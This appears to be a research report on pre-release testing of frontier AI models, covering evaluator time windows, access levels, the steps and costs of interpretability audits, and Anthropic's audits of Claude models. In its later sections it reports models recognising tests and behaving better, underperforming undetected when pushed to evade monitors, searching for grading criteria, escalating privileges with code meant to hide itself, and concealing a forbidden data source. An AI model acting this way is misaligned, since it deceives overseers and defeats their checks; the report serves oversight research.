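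The other is AEF-1, a 2025 standard for running outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. It describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for the various stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems". A minor update might not count as substantially novel. It is debatable whether Fable 5.1 would, since Anthropic numbered it as a minor upgrade but it probably set a capability record.

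Almost none of the windows in the table reach the norm of 20 business days. A one-week window is a quarter of the norm, and METR's time with Mythos 5.1 was half. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the norm. METR's access to GPT-5 comes closest, at 20 business days if it lasted until release. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

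Developers have reasons to resist a longer testing period. Their staff have to support the testers, and a release may have to wait. The model can also change so much over four weeks that the testers' results apply to an outdated version. Charnock and colleagues accept these drawbacks but still favour more time, because testers can then design, debug and repeat their experiments.

Being able to repeat experiments matters most when an audit is meant to inform a release decision. A tester who gets a surprising result on the last day of a one-week window has no time to check whether it was a fluke. With four weeks, the tester can run the experiment again and perhaps try another method. The model may change before release, but a short repeat test on the final version would address much of that problem.

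### The American window of up to 30 days

The United States has a voluntary scheme with a narrower purpose. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the federal government early access to "covered frontier models".

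A model is covered if its ability to carry out cyber operations passes a threshold that the government sets through classified benchmarking. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered. The order may not be read as creating a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered five would still be within the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* omits the "up to" and describes "a window of 30 days".

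Second, the period ends when trusted partners get the model, which can be well before the public release. If partners got the model two weeks before the public, the government could start as early as 44 days before the public release. If both got it on the same day, the government could start at most 30 days before.

An earlier draft offered the government 90 days before public launch, and the longer window concerned industry, according to The Washington Times (2026). Only two gaps between capability records since September 2024 have lasted longer than 90 days, so a competitor could often have overtaken a model while the government was still testing it.

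Thirty calendar days contain at least 20 weekdays, so a developer that offered the maximum would roughly match the European figure. But the access is for the government, not for independent auditors, and the focus is on cyber capability. The order doesn't mention access to activations or other model internals. An agency that wanted to know whether a model was hiding its goals would have to negotiate that access separately.

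The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the scheme has no public definition of a covered model and no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Without that definition, an auditor outside government can't work out in advance which models the scheme will apply to. The paper also objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors but concedes that this would add time.

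In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This helps testers measure dangerous capabilities that refusals would otherwise obscure, but it doesn't show them how the model arrives at an answer.

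### How Washington held up British testing

The UK institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests American models by agreement with their developers. In the autumn of 2026 it learned that these agreements give little protection.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, although comparable US organisations had access, according to the Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had been able to test the earlier Mythos 5, even though that model had also gone only to selected US organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

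On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An administration official told Politico the aim was to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners.

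The administration had reversed the decision by 11 October. The same day, the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the institute models before release, in a story The Straits Times carried as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The dispute was public for less than three weeks, but it shows that when several testers work one after another, the first can use up the time the others need. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before its planned release, and the US government takes the full period allowed by the June order. A British tester that had to wait its turn would get no time unless the developer postponed the release. Testing in parallel avoids this problem, but the developer then has to support all the testers at once.

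Developers also give the UK institute access voluntarily, so the October reversal removed an obstacle but did not guarantee access. An audit plan that depends on the institute needs the developer to agree to access for each model, including a start date.

### Has any outsider looked inside?

None of these testing windows is known to have included the kind of access that an outside audit of a model's internals needs. Charnock and colleagues propose a three-level scale for what testers get, where each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time. The last column of this table applies their scale to interpretability.

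| Level | Access to the model | Time | Can testers do an interpretability audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, written reasoning, snapshots, and versions without safety training | At least 20 business days | No |
| AL2 | As AL1, plus further training on the tester's own data, control over how the model picks words, and the probabilities it gives them | At least 20 business days | No |
| AL3 | As AL2, plus the ability to read and change activations | More than 20 business days | Yes |

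Testers also get more information at each higher level. At AL1, a developer might tell them which subjects it left out of the training data. At AL3, it would give them a detailed breakdown of the data and full reports of its internal tests.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the results. They believe the three levels correspond to the Code of Practice's "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" standards, but the Code is open to other interpretations.

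They class permission to read activations as grey-box access, halfway between black-box and white-box, and reserve "white-box" for testers who can also change activations. A tester with reading access could run a probe for test awareness but could not use steering to check whether the direction the probe found affects behaviour. They list activations under grey-box methods but leave them out of AL2, so a developer could offer everything at AL2 for a full 20 business days and an interpretability audit would still be impossible.

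In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models, whose weights are not public. The studies they cite in favour of white-box access used open models. Later documents give no sign of a change. In Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), Apollo and the auditing organisation AVERI were still asking for access to activations in May. METR tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.1 through an API, an interface to a model on the developer's servers, and mentions the models' written reasoning but not their activations.

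These sources document no case of an outsider examining the activations of a closed frontier model before its release, though an unpublished arrangement may exist. Anthropic has committed to embedding evaluators with deeper access than usual.

Outsiders have sometimes gone beyond ordinary black-box testing. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited o3's written reasoning and measured how often the model then took covert actions. Removing passages where o3 speculated about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model behaved worse when it wasn't thinking about a test, which is strong evidence that ordinary tests can make a model look better behaved than it is. But the method can only remove suspicions the model has written down.

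Anthropic's staff had already looked for signs of test awareness that Mythos Preview did not put into words. Apollo Research cites their analysis, which found such signs in 6.5% of cases, while the model's text mentioned a test in only 0.8%. An outside tester reading the reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company's researchers pushed the model to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This result doesn't show that Astra does the same in normal use, but it weakens the best evidence that outside testers currently get.

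METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI could detect the misbehavior. If later models seem to misbehave less, someone will have to establish whether they have improved or learned to avoid the monitors. METR considers this "impossible to validate" in a traditional pre-release test, because it requires deep access to internal systems.

Apollo proposes that if a developer's own staff use a kind of access in their safety tests, outside evaluators should get something equivalent unless the developer can show they don't need it. Apollo has an interest here, since it tests models for the leading developers, but the principle is sensible and would have made a difference in September. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes white-box analyses by its own staff, while METR worked with prompts and written reasoning.

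The main objection is security, because someone who can read a model's activations may be able to work out parts of its design or recover some of its weights, which a competitor or a hostile state would want. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having testers work on site. They consider AL2 feasible today but describe AL3 as experimental. These security arrangements take staff time to build, so a developer that starts on them when the model is ready will lose part of the testing time.

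More access can partly make up for less time. If testers can see the probabilities behind a model's answers, they need fewer samples to estimate how often it will behave in a given way. But Charnock and colleagues also point out that testers need time to use deeper access, so AL3 comes with more than 20 business days. By that standard, Mythos 5.1's window was less than half as long as an outside interpretability audit would need, even if Anthropic had given testers access to the activations on the first day.

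## The steps of an interpretability audit and the time each takes

Once auditors can read a model's activations, an audit has eight steps. They get a snapshot, prepare their instruments, choose questions and prompts, look for features that might explain the behaviour, test those features by steering, rule out false positives, repeat the key tests on the final snapshot, and write up the result. Useful published figures exist for only two steps, preparing the instruments and looking for features. The times given here for the other six are estimates.

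Auditors rarely get through the steps in one pass, so a schedule that leaves no time to repeat them will usually overrun. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does and testing those descriptions. When a description fails its test, the researcher has to revise it or break the network up differently.

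### Getting a snapshot

The auditor needs the model's saved weights, software that records activations while the model runs, and permission to change those activations. A developer's own staff might arrange all this in a day (an estimate). Outsiders would first need security arrangements, and nobody has published how long those take for a closed frontier model.

Auditors can gain weeks by starting on an early snapshot. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review, and published the system card on 7 April. An auditor could have worked for the 42 days between those dates, but the first results would have described a version that Anthropic was still changing. Anthropic says in the card that its results are from the final snapshot unless noted otherwise. Auditors should record which snapshot each result came from, starting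 on the first day, because this is hard to reconstruct later.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained sparse autoencoders for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. An autoencoder turns a list of activations, $x$, into feature strengths and back again:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

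Here $f(x)$ is the list of feature strengths, which is much longer than $x$, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version of $x$. Training sets the $W$ and $b$ terms. The function $\sigma$ turns a feature off if its strength is below a learned threshold. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the space of activations, and an auditor can later steer along it.

Training minimises this loss:

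$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is the number of active features multiplied by a penalty, $\lambda$. A higher penalty leaves fewer active features to read for each activation but worsens the reconstruction. Researchers choose the balance, and McDougall and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of a good autoencoder.

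The training loss doesn't reward features for making sense to people, so someone has to label them afterwards. Some of the Gemma autoencoders have a million features, too many to label by hand. McDougall and colleagues gave a language model passages that activated a feature and passages that didn't, and asked it to explain the difference. They then gave it the explanation with a shuffled set of passages and asked which ones would activate the feature. A label that passes this test predicts when the feature is active, but the test doesn't measure how the feature affects Gemma's output.

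### What the training costs

For the original Gemma Scope, Google's researchers trained more than 400 autoencoders on 4 to 16 billion word fragments each. This took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, according to *Gemma Scope* (2024), and about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models the autoencoders were for, according to Google DeepMind (2024). For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. These figures can't be converted into days without knowing how many chips Google used. An auditor could also need far less computing, since both suites cover every layer of several models and an audit may need only a few layers of one.

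A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) follows a computation from layer to layer using a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce what the model's neurons contribute at each layer. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is trained to minimize reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that researchers can read more easily, but it only approximates the original. The best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next word fragment as the original on half of the test prompts.

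Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder would take about 210 H100-hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 for one with 9 billion. An H100-hour is one hour of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, so the larger job would take two and a half days on 64 chips. The larger model is 4.5 times the size but would need 18 times the computing time, partly because they assumed more features and more training text for it.

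Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion word fragments. Anthropic does not appear to have published how much compute the training took. Scaling up the estimate for the 9-billion-parameter model by the number of features and the amount of text gives about 123,000 H100-hours, or five days on 1,000 chips. This rough estimate assumes that Haiku's layers match that model's in number and width. A frontier model would probably require more compute, but a leading developer could supply it.

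### Cheaper instruments

A probe takes almost no time by comparison. The test-awareness probe described earlier needed only 32 prompts and some subtraction, which should take minutes once the activations are available (an estimate). Probes suit targeted checks, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that they need carefully chosen data for a well-defined concept, and that they detect correlations, not causes.

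In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to answer questions about activations. An auditor can ask this oracle any question, such as whether a statement is true. The auditor runs the original model on a prompt, saves its activations and inserts them into the oracle's prompt next to the question. The training set had about a million examples, in which the oracle had to answer questions about the model's hidden instructions, classify a text, or predict the words before or after the activations.

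Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 H100-hours. The estimate for a transcoder on a model of similar size is nearly 400 times higher. Training an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model took 90 H200-hours (the H200 is a newer chip), or about 11 hours of elapsed time on eight chips.

The oracles did well against other tools but were far from reliable. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

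Natural language autoencoders need no question at all, which makes them better suited to a broad investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the describing model and the rebuilding model together to minimise the average error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The describing model writes a text description of an activation, and the activation is then rebuilt from that description. Training starts with ordinary text summaries, because without them the model writes nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. After the first stage, the reconstruction typically accounts for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and by the end, 60–80%.

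There appears to be no public figure for how long this training takes on a frontier model. Each doubling of the training steps improves the reconstruction by roughly the same amount, so later gains take many more steps. They may also be unnecessary. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that performance on all their auditing tests improved early in training, but that extended training could make performance on some tests worse. An auditor who is short of time could reasonably stop early, after checking performance on the kind of question they need to answer.

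### What has to be rebuilt for a new model

How much an auditor can reuse depends mainly on whether the new model shares a base model with the old one. A base model is the model a developer has after the initial training on text, before turning it into an assistant. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained the base models' autoencoders a little further instead of training new ones. Karvonen and colleagues used their oracles on further-trained versions of a model without training the oracles any further.

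| Instrument | What it gives the auditor | Published training cost | For a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one chosen concept | None found; minutes (estimate) | Rebuild with the same prompts |
| Sparse autoencoder | A stock of features at one point in the model | Over 20% of GPT-3's computing for a suite of 400 | Train further if the base is the same, otherwise retrain |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Features and the links between them | 210 H100-hours (2 billion parameters) to 3,844 (9 billion) | Retrain for a new base; test before reusing on the same base |
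| Activation oracle | Answers to the auditor's questions | 10 H100-hours (8 billion parameters); 90 H200-hours (70 billion) | Reuse if the base is the same, otherwise retrain |
| Natural language autoencoder | Descriptions in plain sentences | None found | Retrain for a new base; test before reusing on the same base |

A developer's own auditors can train their interpretability tools on the base model while colleagues are still turning it into an assistant. The most compute-intensive work would then be done before the audit starts. Outside auditors can't do this unless the developer gives them the base model or lends them its tools.

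### Choosing questions and prompts

For a targeted check, the auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the thing under study. For a broad investigation, the best starting points are odd results from behavioural testing and transcripts from training, along with some ordinary prompts for comparison. There are no public figures for how long preparing the prompts takes, but two days for 50 prompts is a plausible estimate.

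Pairs of prompts also help when the model has switched off the important feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that a familiar name suppresses. A trace of a question about Michael Jordan would not show them, because a trace includes only active features. The researchers found them by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

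Before looking at any activations, the auditor should also write down what would count as a problem. Among millions of features, the auditor can easily find one afterwards that seems to fit a story.

### Finding candidate features

Most of the published evidence on human effort comes from circuit tracing, in which a researcher follows one response through the replacement model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They then computed an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", as well as a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

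The raw graph is too large to read, so software removes about nine-tenths of the features, losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links often remain. A researcher then labels each feature by reading examples of text that activate it, and groups features with related meanings. Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping labour-intensive.

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing that picture can take longer. In the accompanying blog post, Anthropic wrote that the work takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. A frontier model's reasoning can be thousands of words long, and the company wrote that to handle this, both the method and the way people make sense of its results would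 have to improve.

These times are only for successful analyses. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they don't report how long they spent on the rest. Some failures came from how the method treats attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between words. The graphs show what information moved but not why. When Haiku picked the right year for the end of the Second World War from three options, the graph showed a feature marking option B as correct, but not how the model had identified it.

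Other failures came from gaps in the transcoder. One prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error, meaning activity the transcoder could not reproduce, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. An auditor should expect more of these failures than the average suggests, because people trying to misuse a model often write strange prompts.

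Labels can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, where they could check every feature against every possible sum. They had taken one feature to mean that the answer ends in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't check features for refusal or deception this exhaustively. Ameisen told Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* that the Golden Gate Bridge feature also turned out to be closer to awe at the bridge's beauty.

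Reading sentences from a natural language autoencoder should be quicker than labelling features, but there appear to be no published timings. Software can do much of the reading. To measure test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 word fragments from each transcript and had an AI model grade the descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model 97% of the time. At an assumed minute each, that check would take one person about three hours.

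### Testing by steering

To test the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. The Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

They settled their labels and groups before measuring any of these effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. They also gave most weight to changes in the model's output. The way the method holds activations fixed guarantees that some internal effects will match the graph, so those matches are weak evidence for it.

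Steering can also keep an auditor from dropping a finding. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score AI responses, including a bias toward chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "chocolate". In the graph, the features for the scoring biases had only a weak influence on that answer, but when the researchers suppressed those features, the model answered "vegetables".

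An auditor can steer a model by editing a natural language autoencoder's description of its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of a model planning to rhyme with "rabbit" so that it referred to a mouse instead. They converted both versions back into activations and steered the model along the difference. When the steering was strong enough, it changed the rhyme about half the time, so one failed attempt doesn't show that a description is wrong.

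None of these studies reports the time each test took. Two hours per explained prompt is a reasonable estimate if the software is ready.

### Ruling out false positives

Steering hard enough in almost any direction will disturb a model, so the first control is to steer with the same strength in a random direction. If the behaviour changes just as much, the effect is not specific to the feature.

Instruments that answer in words need another control. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an activation oracle may infer the text around an activation and answer from that text. The auditor could then have learned everything in the answer from the prompt alone. To check for this, the auditor can give the prompt to an ordinary language model and ask it the same question.

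Natural language autoencoders have a related weakness, because their training rewards any description from which the activation can be reconstructed, whether or not the description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev with a similar tool. The tool's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this distinction in its title. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own tests, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training.

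In tests, a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words, and broad themes were more reliable than specific details. Both checks are quick, but they were tested only on claims about the text. An auditor mostly wants to check claims about the model's intentions, and there are no known answers to compare those with.

The best way to check an explanation is with a different kind of evidence. When early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian and other languages, the descriptions suggested the model had decided that the user was not a native English speaker. Researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language. Such a search can take anywhere from an hour to a week, and an outsider may not be able to do it. The three-day estimate for this step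 assumes access to the training data.

### The final snapshot and the write-up

The auditor should repeat the tests behind every important finding once the developer has finished changing the model. This is much quicker than the original work because the prompts, features and steering strengths are already settled. An estimated two days should be enough if the instruments still work on the final snapshot. The auditor can check the instruments first by remeasuring their reconstruction error. If it has risen sharply, they need more training.

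Writing the report might take another three days, including time for the developer to check it for errors. The report should give the findings, the number of prompts the auditors tried, and the share they explained.

### A worked example with 50 prompts

One person tracing 50 short prompts at three hours each would need 150 hours, or nearly four 40-hour weeks. If one in four traces succeeds, the person would explain about a dozen prompts, which works out to 12 hours of work for each. With so few prompts, the number explained could plausibly range from 7 to 18 by chance.

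The three-hour figure is an assumption based on Anthropic's "a few" hours. If the auditor could recognise a hopeless prompt after an hour, the total would fall to about 75 hours. Longer prompts would raise it.

The table adds the other steps, in eight-hour working days. It assumes a broad investigation by a developer's own staff. They need five days to train their instruments, and they choose the prompts during that time.

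| Step | One person | Three people | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a snapshot and its activations | 1 | 1 | Estimate |
| Train instruments and choose prompts | 5 | 5 | Estimate from published computing costs |
| Trace 50 prompts | 19 | 7 | Published effort per prompt |
| Steer on a dozen explained prompts | 3 | 1 | Estimate |
| Rule out false positives | 3 | 1 | Estimate |
| Repeat key tests on the final snapshot | 2 | 2 | Estimate |
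| Write up | 3 | 3 | Estimate |
| **Total** | **36** | **20** | |

Tripling the staff cuts the total from about seven weeks to four. Extra people help most with tracing, because each can take a separate batch of prompts, and they shorten the steering tests and the checks for false positives. They do little for the other steps, because training speeds up with more chips and only the developer can provide access or finish the model sooner. The extra people must already know how to do the work, since Lindsey and colleagues warn that their tracing software takes time to master.

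A targeted check can skip the tracing and most of the instrument training. By the same estimates, the remaining work would take one person less than three weeks, and probably much less, because a single question needs fewer tests.

### How an audit goes wrong in a hurry

Auditors who are running late are likely to cut the last steps, such as repeating the tests on the final snapshot, because they already have something to report. Suppose a team finds a feature for test awareness in a snapshot from three weeks before release, and the developer then trains the model further. The feature may now respond to something slightly different, or the model may represent test awareness in a new direction that the old feature misses. The team could then mistake a low reading on the released model for low test awareness, when the feature no longer measures it reliably.

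A team that is running out of time cuts steering next. With 12 labelled graphs and one day left, it can either test a few of them by steering or write up all 12. Writing up all 12 makes a more impressive report, but some of the labels will probably be wrong, as they were even for simple addition. The developer might then retrain the model to suppress a feature that never caused the problem. It would be better to publish three tested findings and list the other nine as leads.

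The most dangerous mistake is to treat finding nothing as proof of safety. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that if their methods found no problem, this would be only "a very modest update" against the idea that a model is dangerous. The 50-prompt audit shows why. Suppose a harmful mechanism is at work in one of every 20 prompts, and the auditor can explain one prompt in four. The chance of missing it in all 50 is

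$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20}\times\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{50}\approx 0.53$$

So the audit would miss the mechanism more often than not. If the method worked on every prompt, the chance of missing it would be 8%. To reduce that chance to 5% at the actual success rate, the auditor would need about 240 prompts, which would take one person 18 weeks to trace. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that harmful mechanisms are no harder to trace than harmless ones and that the auditor recognises a harmful mechanism on sight.

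Even a faster instrument, such as an activation oracle, can fail to report a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor can guard against this by planting the concept in a few test prompts and checking that the oracle reports it. This check takes an estimated hour or so. Without it, a "no" from the oracle is very weak evidence that the concept is absent.

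## Interpretability audits carried out before releases in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published interpretability findings with most of its major models since September 2025. The audits below are evidence of what a developer can finish before a release, but none has a stated duration.

| Model | Released | Main questions | Version examined | Type | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | What changed inside the model during training? Does it behave well because it recognises tests? | Early and final snapshots | Broad, then targeted | None |
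| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | Which training episodes look worrying from the inside? Why does the model sometimes act recklessly? | Several early versions | Broad, with targeted checks | Fixes to some training problems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | Does test awareness affect behaviour? | – | Broad, with a targeted check | None known |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | Where do the model's internals disagree with what it writes? Does it think about who is grading it? | Versions from during training | Broad, with targeted checks | Fixes to some training problems |
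| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | Where do the model's internals disagree with what it writes? | One early snapshot | Broad | None |

For several models, starting with Mythos Preview, Anthropic also monitored the model's internals during training. This monitoring is hard to classify because the researchers chose in advance which concepts to look for but not which episodes they would find. It appears in the table as broad.

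### Sonnet 4.5 and the first audit

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They checked that the autoencoder worked about as well on other snapshots, then ranked the features that had changed most between an early snapshot and the final model.

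On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several of the features that had grown most represented fake or fictional material. One that the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content" had grown the most on two of the test sets. Features hardly changed on ordinary documents from the training data, so the model had apparently come to represent the tests in particular as artificial. It also described them as artificial more often in its answers. Anthropic then narrowed the audit to whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests.

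A cheaper method pointed the same way. Logit diff amplification compares the scores, or logits, that two versions of a model give to each possible next word fragment, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}})$$

Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the old model, 0 gives the new one, and 1 gives an exaggerated version of the new one. The exaggerated Sonnet 4.5 described scenarios as tests more often, and often earlier in its answer. This method needs no trained instrument, so an auditor could run it on the first day.

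To find out whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers steered it away from 14 directions linked to test awareness, one at a time. The table compares the results with those of the older Sonnet 4.

| Test set | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, inhibited | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
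| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

Inhibiting ten random features with the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model did not cause the effect by itself. Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on the honeypots therefore depended on recognising them. But even the worst result was slightly better than Sonnet 4's normal behaviour, and the gap was wide on research sabotage. With 50 prompts, "a few percent" means only one response or a handful.

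The researchers also repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot, where inhibition increased the rate of misaligned actions much more, in some cases above Sonnet 4's. An audit that stopped at that snapshot would have reached a more pessimistic conclusion than the released model warranted.

The researchers also tested, without steering, whether natural variation in the features predicted which of 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot would be misaligned. It did so only weakly, so test awareness explains at most a small part of the model's behaviour. None of the features that changed most during training related to deception or secrecy, though Anthropic called these experiments "far from airtight".

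### Mythos Preview

By April 2026 Anthropic had more interpretability tools, and it used several on Claude Mythos Preview. It trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through a post-training snapshot. It also built a natural language autoencoder from an earlier version of the model and used the half that describes activations in words. Researchers found directions for emotions and character traits by comparing the model's activations on contrasting texts. They ran these analyses on various early versions, so the behaviour they found may not be typical of the final model.

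The broad part of the audit covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. Researchers listed concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (earning the reward without properly doing the task) and found features that matched them. They periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged those where a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. Claude sorted these into groups and removed the uninteresting ones, such as fiction about a scheming character. People then read the most worrying groups.

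In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for its grading criteria and eventually found them. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search. In another episode, a bug had removed the tool for deleting files, so the model emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing became active while the model considered this workaround. Emptying the files solved the task, but rewarding the model for something it represents as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions.

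Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that this monitoring found, but never used feature activity directly as a training signal. That goes some way towards keeping the audit separate from training, as Amodei wanted.

The most worrying findings were about cover-ups, which the researchers examined in two transcripts from internal use. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to inject code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave the harmless reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active, and one description read "cleanup to avoid detection".

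In the other transcript, the model had instructions not to read certain database records. An overly broad search showed it the answer anyway, and it submitted that answer without saying where it came from and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so the discovery was probably an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a careful reader could have caught this case without interpretability. The first case is a better argument for interpretability because the written explanation there was plausible. Anthropic did not see this behaviour in the final version.

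Steering tests gave reason for caution about trying to make a model safer by switching off a bad feature. In one session, the model searched for login credentials in the memory of a running process. When researchers strengthened an "unsafe and risky code" feature, the model tended to refuse the task. When they weakened it, the model stopped considering the credential search and worked by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misbehaviour more common, while higher strengths led to refusals. An auditor who tests only one strength can therefore misjudge what a feature does, and testing several takes longer.

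Steering the model towards certain emotions also had an effect that few auditors would have written a targeted check for. Peaceful or relaxed states made destructive actions more likely, while frustration or paranoia made them less likely. The negative states led the model to deliberate more before acting.

The targeted part of the audit looked for unspoken test awareness in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. An AI grader read descriptions of the model's activations at the start of each reply. It found no awareness in 83.0% of replies, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%, most of it unspoken. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, it found awareness in only seven of about 2,700 replies. This suggests that the method doesn't report test awareness indiscriminately, but coding work is much less dramatic than the simulated scenarios, some of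 which threatened the model with shutdown. A probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

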